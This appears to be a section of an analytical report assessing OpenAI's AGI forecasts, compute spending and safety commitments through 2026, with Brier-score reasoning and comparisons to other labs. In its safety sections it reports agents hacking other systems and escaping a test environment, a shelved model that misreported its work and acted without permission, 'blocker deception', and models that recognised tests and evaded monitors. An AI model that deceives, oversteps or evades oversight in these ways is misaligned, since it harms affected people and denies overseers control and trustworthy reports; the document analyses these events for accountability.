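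Believing in AGI would not be enough to justify OpenAI's spending commitments. Its leaders would also need to expect customers to pay a great deal fairly soon. At Stanford, Altman said he could imagine building "PhD level intelligence" in every field and seeing no change in the world's economic growth for years. If that happened, OpenAI could succeed at its research and still be unable to pay for its data centers.

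Partners' money weakens the inference further. Suppose a $100 billion data center will earn $150 billion if demand booms and nothing if it doesn't. A company that paid for all of it would need to think a boom was at least 67% likely to expect a profit. If OpenAI instead puts in $10 billion and a partner puts in $90 billion, and in a boom OpenAI gets $50 billion and the partner gets $100 billion, OpenAI comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of a boom is over 20%. OpenAI can therefore order the same data center with much less confidence in demand.

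The most useful figure would be how OpenAI divides its compute between serving customers and developing new models. If OpenAI spent heavily on research that no current product needs, using its own cash and under contracts it can't cancel, that would be good evidence that its leaders expect something far beyond today's AI. A prospectus should at least show how much the company owes under its contracts. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders mostly have totals leaked from presentations to investors and partners, which the company wrote to raise money or close a deal.

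## Scoring Altman's forecasts of AGI

OpenAI's spending is only weak evidence of whether its leaders expect AGI. Altman has also made forecasts about AGI and what AI will be able to do, and some are now old enough to check.

### How to score a forecast

A reader should write down the forecast's deadline, the definition of AGI, what would count as failure and who will decide before looking at what happened, because anyone who does this afterwards can choose whichever meaning gives the verdict they want.

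In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought the world could see "superintelligence in a few thousand days". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, the forecast points to a date between 2030 and 2038. Altman said only that this was possible, so he would not have been wrong even if 2038 passed without superintelligence.

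The usual measure for a forecast that comes with a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by always saying 50%.

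Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90% to sound confident or 50% to sound cautious raises the expected score to 0.25. A single result proves little about a forecaster, because an event correctly given a 90% chance will still fail to happen one time in ten.

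Altman rarely gives probabilities, so outsiders can score his forecasts only roughly. If he says something "may" happen, he could mean anything from 30% to 70%. If it does happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.49, much worse than a coin toss, while a 70% forecast scores 0.09, much better. Stronger wording is less ambiguous. "I'd be very surprised" if something didn't happen presumably means at least 90%, which scores 0.01 or less if he is right and 0.81 or more if he is wrong.

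### Two years of statements about AGI

| Date | What Altman said | What he meant by AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | AGI will arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less" | A milestone well short of superintelligence |
| January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" |
| August 2025 | The term is losing its relevance | Moved: AGI has become harder to define |
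| February 2026 | "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | Moved within days, from a literal claim to a "spiritual" one |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Moved: a different term, also undefined |
| August 2026 | OpenAI will have AGI internally by the end of the year | Moved: OpenAI's own standard, with no agreed test |
| September 2026 | Extreme capability matters more than whether a model is exactly AGI | Moved: better than people at most economic work, with no mention of autonomy |
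| December 2026 | "We are on the eve of the singularity" | No definition |

Altman made the December 2024 remark in an interview at a New York Times conference. Alex Heath, writing for The Verge, thought Altman was trying to lower expectations. Altman said that after AGI the world would go on "in mostly the same way", with a long stretch before superintelligence. That made AGI sound less important than OpenAI had once suggested, and easier to reach.

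A month later he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. This was a claim about OpenAI's knowledge, so the absence of AGI in 2025 doesn't refute it. His remarks in February 2026 are stronger evidence against it. The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him telling Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then explaining a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. If OpenAI still needs that many breakthroughs, it knows which direction to take but not yet how to build AGI.

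Altman had some reason to tire of the term "AGI". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quoted him in January 2025 as saying that, for each of the five levels OpenAI uses to track progress, you could find people who would call it AGI. The levels run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. If the lowest level counts, OpenAI had AGI when it released ChatGPT in 2022. By August he thought the term was losing relevance, and the blog Eschaton's *Ah, Well, Nevertheless* (2025) cited that remark, alongside his January claim to be confident about building AGI, as evidence of a "fraud". That goes too far, since a person can be confident of building something and still find that people disagree about what to call it. But if he gives up on the term after using it in a forecast, nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

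The August 2026 forecast is the most useful of the eight because it has a firm deadline. Altman made it in interviews with Heath (2026) for TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarised it in two ways: that OpenAI would declare it had achieved AGI internally, and that it would have an internal system meeting its own standard. OpenAI could make that declaration whatever its system could do, and outsiders can't test an internal system. Latent Space noted that readers online had asked which benchmark OpenAI was using and what event to look for by the end of the year.

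Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, reportedly put progress at about 80%. This is an estimate of how far OpenAI had come, not of its probability of success, so it cannot be scored with a Brier score. A project can be 80% complete and still have almost no chance of being finished.

Whether Altman's forecast is scored as correct will depend as much on who judges it as on the deadline. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If Brockman's judgment is accepted, Altman's forecast came true about four months early. But Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", by which time no contract depended on the term. Siegler concluded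 that AGI had become a marketing term.

Later that month an interviewer asked Altman whether AGI meant AI that "outperforms humans at most economically viable work". He said yes, according to the transcript in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but warned against "getting too hung up" on exact definitions. The interviewer's definition is easier to meet than the charter's because it doesn't require autonomy. The charter's definition is the better one for scoring the August forecast, because OpenAI wrote it years before it had a model to promote.

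Claims about the "singularity" are no easier to score. The term usually means a point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman said we were in it. In December, he said we were on the eve of it, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). Taken literally, these remarks, less than five months apart, contradict each other. Altman was probably speaking loosely, which is a good reason not to score either one.

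### The forecasts that held up

Altman's forecasts have done better when he described what AI would do without calling it AGI. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune carried the interview). A year later an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations and that carried a $1 million prize. On any reasonable reading, the forecast came true more than three years early, so it scores 0.01 or better.

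He also said in 2025 that models built as soon as 2026 could be "quite surprising". That is too vague to score, but it has held up well. Altman said he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon, so he was too cautious on this point, although critics accuse him of hype.

The date of a forecast is easy to get wrong. In June 2026, Fortune repeated the same Die Welt remark as possibly Altman's "boldest prediction yet", though it said the interview took place in late 2025. A reader who missed that would have thought Altman was still looking as far ahead as 2030 for such models after months of rapid progress.

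His forecast about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, was roughly right but somewhat early. In January 2025 he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as TIME reported. OpenAI has since published figures on its own researchers, who should be among the earliest adopters. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. So agents did change how at least one company works, but the large change came in 2026. Altman deserves partial credit, since he wrote only that this "may" happen in 2025.

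Another forecast has a clear deadline but no agreed measure. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reported Altman's suggestion that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. Nobody has an agreed way to add up intellectual capacity, so in 2029 his supporters and critics could both claim they were right. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported his prediction, made at an Amazon conference on December 1, 2026, that AI's acceleration would continue through 2027. That forecast also lacks a measure, but a reader can still fix this by choosing one now. Steady progress on that measure wouldn't confirm the forecast, because acceleration means that the pace increases.

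### The automated research intern

On October 28, 2025, Altman said OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). These targets are more specific than his remarks about AGI because each has a date and a job.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It offered several measurements:

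- For every workday of human labor, the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort. As recently as May, agents had been running for less time in total than people worked.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more compute.
- Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of varying difficulty. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded.
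- People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.
- High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents produced.

The 3.1 figure is the easiest to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total.

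The figure on human help is more informative, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but it also covers tasks shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI wrote that agents still needed significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks, so they probably needed even more help with work that would take a person several days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. The complaint about the definition is the most serious, because the definition may have become easier to meet. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the goal as a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI's September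 wording refers to human direction rather than autonomy and doesn't mention discoveries.

AI Productivity was paraphrasing, though, and "intern" always suggested someone who needs supervision. OpenAI's models had also passed the test of small discoveries by then, since Astra had helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI probably met the target on time in the ordinary sense of "intern", but it failed to meet the stricter version, in which the system works by itself. Someone who had given the target a 60% chance in October 2025 would score 0.16 on the lenient reading and 0.36 on the strict one.

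### The researcher due in March 2028

Agreeing now on how to test the 2028 forecast would help avoid the same argument that year. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took Altman to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible, since a doctoral student can run her own project under supervision. But "supervision" could also mean that someone corrects the system every few hours.

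A fair test might use 20 research questions that outside scientists choose, each about three months' work for a skilled researcher. The system would have to plan the work, run the experiments and write up the results, and people could step in only to approve spending or stop something dangerous. If independent reviewers judged at least half of the projects sound, OpenAI would have met its target. Planning is probably the part to watch, because OpenAI's researchers were handing it over least in 2026.

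### How other forecasters compare

Altman's dates look less extreme next to those of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the two best-known forecasters at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hassabis runs the laboratory and co-founded it with Legg. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's view, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported Legg's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

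| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, August 2026 | AGI by OpenAI's own standard, internally | By the end of 2026 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% likely before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median date of 2050 |
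| Panel of superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median date of 2047 |

Only Legg's forecast can be given a Brier score. The score will be about 0.12 if he is right and 0.42 if he is wrong, provided that people agree on what counts as minimal AGI.

Altman's forecast and the panel's differ by more than 20 years partly because they concern different milestones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that beats people at *most* valuable work, while the panel considered AI that beats the best tenth of professionals in *every* desk-based occupation. A single profession in which AI is slow to reach that level could delay the panel's milestone for decades. The panel also answered before the summer's advances in mathematics, which might have made some of its dates earlier. On the other hand, its medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be later if forecasters had to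 allow for the possibility that it never arrives.

Forecasts were similarly split in January 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, Musk and Amodei both predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026, while a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers had put the chance at 10% by 2027. People who run AI companies have given earlier dates than others have. They know more about unreleased models, but they also have a stronger financial incentive to predict early dates.

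### Changing his mind or raising money

Altman may have grown bolder because AI improved faster than he expected. He may also talk about AGI because it helps OpenAI raise money. Futurism noted that his January 2025 claim fitted perfectly with the company's pitch that it could build economically useful AI if investors supplied enough money and computing power. The October 2025 targets came out on the day OpenAI completed its reorganisation, and the forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 came shortly before the company set out to raise $30 billion. Some readers of the August forecast suspected a link to the stock listing.

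This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI is nearly always raising money. If it talks to investors in eight months out of twelve, two-thirds of Altman's statements would fall in those months even if he picked his dates at random. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that can pay for much of its research out of advertising, and they also expect AGI soon. So people can believe in short timelines without having a fundraising motive.

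Altman has also played AGI down when hype would have helped him. In January 2025, when rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough, he told fans to lower their expectations. His February 2026 retraction is harder to interpret, because declaring AGI could still have affected Microsoft's contractual rights, and a lawyer might have advised him to retract.

Altman's changing definitions of AGI are the best evidence for the commercial explanation. Someone who only learns that AI is progressing faster should bring the date forward and leave the definition alone, but Altman has changed both. Better models explain why he expects more from AI each year, but not why he described AGI as a literal goal in one interview and a spiritual one a few days later. Commercial convenience explains that better, though so does carelessness with a word that few people use consistently.

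Some further evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- OpenAI's internal forecasts from the summer of 2026 would show whether Altman gave his board and research staff the same date that he gave TIME.
- A public statement that AGI had slipped, made while OpenAI was raising money, would be costly and therefore good evidence of sincerity.
- OpenAI's prospectus will show whether the company repeats his forecast, and on what basis, once investors can sue over it.
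- An outside test for the automated researcher, agreed well before March 2028, would stop OpenAI from choosing an easier definition later.

Until some of this exists, Altman's forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve to be taken seriously, since his clearest one came true early. A forecast that OpenAI will reach "AGI" by a certain date deserves much less weight unless he says how people outside the company could tell that the forecast had failed.

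## Testing whether safety outranks business

Altman loses little if a forecast about AGI fails, but a promise to put safety ahead of business could cost OpenAI billions of dollars. He came close to making such a promise on September 11, 2026, in an interview where he also ruled out a stock listing that year. He said "we will not put the world in harm's way". According to Fortune's summary, he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case that people could control and monitor it and that it would follow human intent. Fortune also reported him as saying that safety, not business pressure, had to set the company's pace.

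A safety case, which aviation and nuclear companies also write, is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI was still working out its version when Altman spoke. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework for the documents that should come before any further frontier training. If Altman's standard is read strictly, OpenAI was already training models without meeting it, though on a looser reading "credible" covers whatever evidence the company had at the time.

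### What counts as a test

Keeping a promise is evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of business only when doing so loses the company money or weakens its position against rivals. Even then, the company may have had other reasons to do the same thing. Suppose OpenAI delays a model for a month and gives up $500 million in sales. If its lawyers expected that it would have to pay $600 million in damages after an immediate release, a company indifferent to safety would have delayed too. A reader therefore needs to estimate roughly how much OpenAI gave up and list its other possible motives.

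### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people within four years. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then. This was a substantial commitment because chips were scarce, as Altman had told the Senate two months earlier.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

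Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman added that they would accept later releases if a model took longer to reach their safety bar. That summer OpenAI told a group of senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which said the team's work was in addition to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT.

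The restated pledge covers more compute but defines safety more loosely. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and has 2,000 now. The original pledge required 20 units, which is 1% of today's total, while the restated one would require 400. But "safety" across the company could include filtering spam accounts or monitoring paying customers, which OpenAI would do anyway. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it kept either version. On the available evidence, it failed this test. The promise was specific, keeping it would have taken scarce chips away from products, and the people who were supposed to get the chips said they didn't.

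### The pause in the summer of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers that its agents are attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Late July | It pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | It says its unreleased model Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability |
| August 18 | It announces the pause |
| August 28 | It restarts its largest training run |
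| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Another agent gets out of its test environment, and OpenAI pauses again |
| September 28 | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 16 | California sues |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun. The public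 learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked it.

OpenAI's written policy played a part in the decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune, so the company was keeping an earlier promise that had become expensive.

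OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but didn't give a total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI earned that much in one to three hours at its third-quarter pace.

Delaying Astra probably cost far more. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $40 billion in mid-August to about $50 billion by the end of September. If Astra caused the whole rise and could have gone on sale four weeks earlier, the delay cost nearly $800 million in sales. Both assumptions favor a high estimate, since OpenAI sold other products and had not announced a release date. The cost would be higher if some customers left for a rival in August and never returned.

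OpenAI also took on the lasting expense of new monitoring, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the cost of the compute being monitored. It later extended such monitoring to customers' use of Astra with outside tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

OpenAI also gave up some of its competitive position. Anthropic said that month that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Constellation Research thought OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of model releases.

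OpenAI had other reasons to pause. It needed to secure its systems after its agents had attacked another company, and it was preparing for a stock listing. It also had legal duties to consider. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document tying its safety practices to new rules in California and the European Union. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

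These motives could easily have been enough to justify the pause. OpenAI's valuation in the autumn was $1.25 trillion. If another scandal would reduce that by 5%, and the pause made such a scandal five percentage points less likely, it was worth about $3 billion to shareholders, or roughly four times the estimated loss of sales. A company run purely for profit might therefore have done the same, though that doesn't make Altman insincere. Toner, who voted to dismiss him in 2023 and has little reason to flatter him, called the pause a positive sign.

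### Was Astra ready?

OpenAI seems to have improved Astra a good deal before releasing it, and the pause would mean little if it hadn't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

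A perfect score on a limited number of tests doesn't rule out rare failures. It wouldn't be very surprising for a model that misbehaves almost 3% of the time to behave well in 100 tests out of 100. That failure rate is too high for a product that customers use millions of times a day. OpenAI said monitoring was one of the three safeguards it relied on, but it reported in Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It released Astra anyway, with extra monitoring.

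*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes the next failure. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The harm was apparently slight, but OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new security rules just 23 days earlier. The company admitted to "a gap in our controls", published a report within a week and stopped running its most capable models in research. It set no end date, and training would resume when it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for other holes. OpenAI was not meeting Altman's standard when he described it on September 11, though it acted on the standard once it discovered the failure.

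### The shelved model and its successor

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company gave up a finished product that was due to go on sale within weeks. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

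Shelving the model left OpenAI without a new flagship for between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have come out. A rough ceiling on the lost sales is about $3 billion, which is what that autumn's shortfall of almost 20% against internal projections would come to if it lasted all quarter. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and so did GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as the shelved one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol's prices.

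Besides safety, the main possible explanation is product quality. A business that pays an agent to update its accounts doesn't want one that lies about having finished or opens files it was told not to open. The two faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe also made it a worse product. Legal exposure mattered too, because OpenAI had admitted to a second escape three days earlier, and releasing a model that its own staff had found prone to overstepping would have looked terrible in court.

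The successor came out on November 17, priced 20% below GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI therefore recovered part of what the delay had cost by selling a better model.

The published safety results are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this fault, under the name "blocker deception". The company reduced the problem by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, but customers who use the models some other way may not get them.

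That fault resembles one of the two that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have lowered the bar after a disappointing quarter. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI didn't publish the bar or the shelved model's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted two other results in the card. The model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both weaken a safety case, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that make its own evidence look weaker.

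### Safeguards that came late

Everything OpenAI did well on safety in 2026 came after its agents had attacked someone. On August 18 it admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. Kahn reported that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some that involved government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

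OpenAI's best excuse is that it has to relax some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives this as the reason the July agents were running with reduced safeguards. This explains why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they could get out. OpenAI also said that the protections on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI could have stopped its agents with protections it already used for customers, but it did not use them in its own laboratory, where the models were less tested.

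California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. OpenAI's complaint that the state unfairly singled it out over an industry-wide problem has some merit, because Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, after the company had accidentally given them internet access. But a danger that the whole industry had identified is easier to foresee, so the complaint also supports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

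The state has not proved anything yet. The most useful evidence of OpenAI's intentions to come out of the lawsuit may be internal messages from before July. If engineers asked for stronger isolation and managers refused because it would slow research, OpenAI put business ahead of safety. If nobody thought of it, the failing was carelessness instead. Brockman told reporters in September that at Astra's level of capability safety "has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. The wording suggests that safety had not been the top priority before, though he may have meant only that the stakes had risen.

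OpenAI's controls have tightened since. In August, its staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause a suspicious run. By November, the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since the 35 seconds doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

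### A harder test

In each of these cases OpenAI was under scrutiny and the delay lasted weeks. A harder test would need a flaw that customers wouldn't notice, a long delay and no recent scandal.

Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI is a listed company with an unreleased model that would bring in $2 billion a month in sales. It has promised in writing not to release any model unless outside testers find that its monitors catch at least 95% of attempts to deceive them. The testers find that the monitors catch only 85%. Customers want the model, and a rival has just released one like it. Holding it back for six months would cost OpenAI $12 billion in sales, more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI waited anyway, that would be strong evidence that safety outranked business.

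The rival matters because OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI can reasonably argue that its restraint achieves little if a less careful company releases the same capability. It has since asked for limits that bind everyone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman, Brockman and the company, reports their argument that a lab that holds back alone loses ground. Shared rules would probably make everyone safer, but they would make Altman's promise harder to test, because OpenAI would give up less by keeping it.

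Two easier checks could be done sooner. OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 Astra through the tests in the GPT-6.2 system card and publish the scores, which would show whether its standard changed between September and November. When the four years of the 2023 compute pledge end in July 2027, OpenAI could also publish how much compute it gave to research on controlling superintelligent AI, listed separately from the compute it used to monitor its products.

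## How often AI companies and other firms keep public commitments

OpenAI apparently failed to give its superalignment team the compute it had promised. How much to infer about OpenAI from this depends partly on how often companies in a similar position break similar promises. Nobody has a complete count of corporate promises, but researchers have measured parts of the problem.

### The White House commitments

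In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled the quarter of cases where they disagreed. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

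| Commitment | Average score | OpenAI's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | 35% | 100% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% | 100% |
| Secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% | 67% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% | 71% |
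| Research the risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% |

The average company scored 53% overall. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. (The paper also gives 23% for model weights. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in the text and full marks in a chart. The lower figure fits the statement that 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing.)

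These scores measure only disclosed behaviour. A company that did all 30 things but documented 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that did only 15 and documented them all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had met each question on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

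A high score can also reflect good publicity. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research, although it had broken up its superalignment team seven months before the cut-off. The scorers ignored press reports and leaks, so they could not count Fortune's reporting that the team never got its chips. They denied OpenAI the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is also inflated, because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

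OpenAI is best compared with its closest rivals, the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading AI developers. The forum's six members took the top six places. OpenAI scored 83% and the other five averaged about 73%, a difference of about three questions out of 30. This is good evidence that OpenAI documented its safety work at least as well as its peers did through 2024, but the score does not measure the share of its promises that OpenAI keeps.

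For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalised companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

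The grades therefore depend a good deal on the graders. One finding depends on them less because it concerns published policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached set danger levels, and all four had reversed earlier bans on military use. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so they could not consider OpenAI's pauses that summer.

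### Rules that other companies changed or stretched

Google's founders changed their minds about advertising long before Altman did. In 1998, as doctoral students at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted in the paper introducing their search engine that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google began selling ads in 2000, and advertising became its main source of revenue. In a letter to investors before the company's 2004 stock listing, the founders explained that Google labelled its ads and took no payment for its search results.

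OpenAI made nearly the same promise when it announced ads in 2026. Brin and Page's criticism of advertising in 1998 and Altman's in 2024 were opinions, so none of the three broke a promise. But anyone who relied on those opinions would have misjudged both companies.

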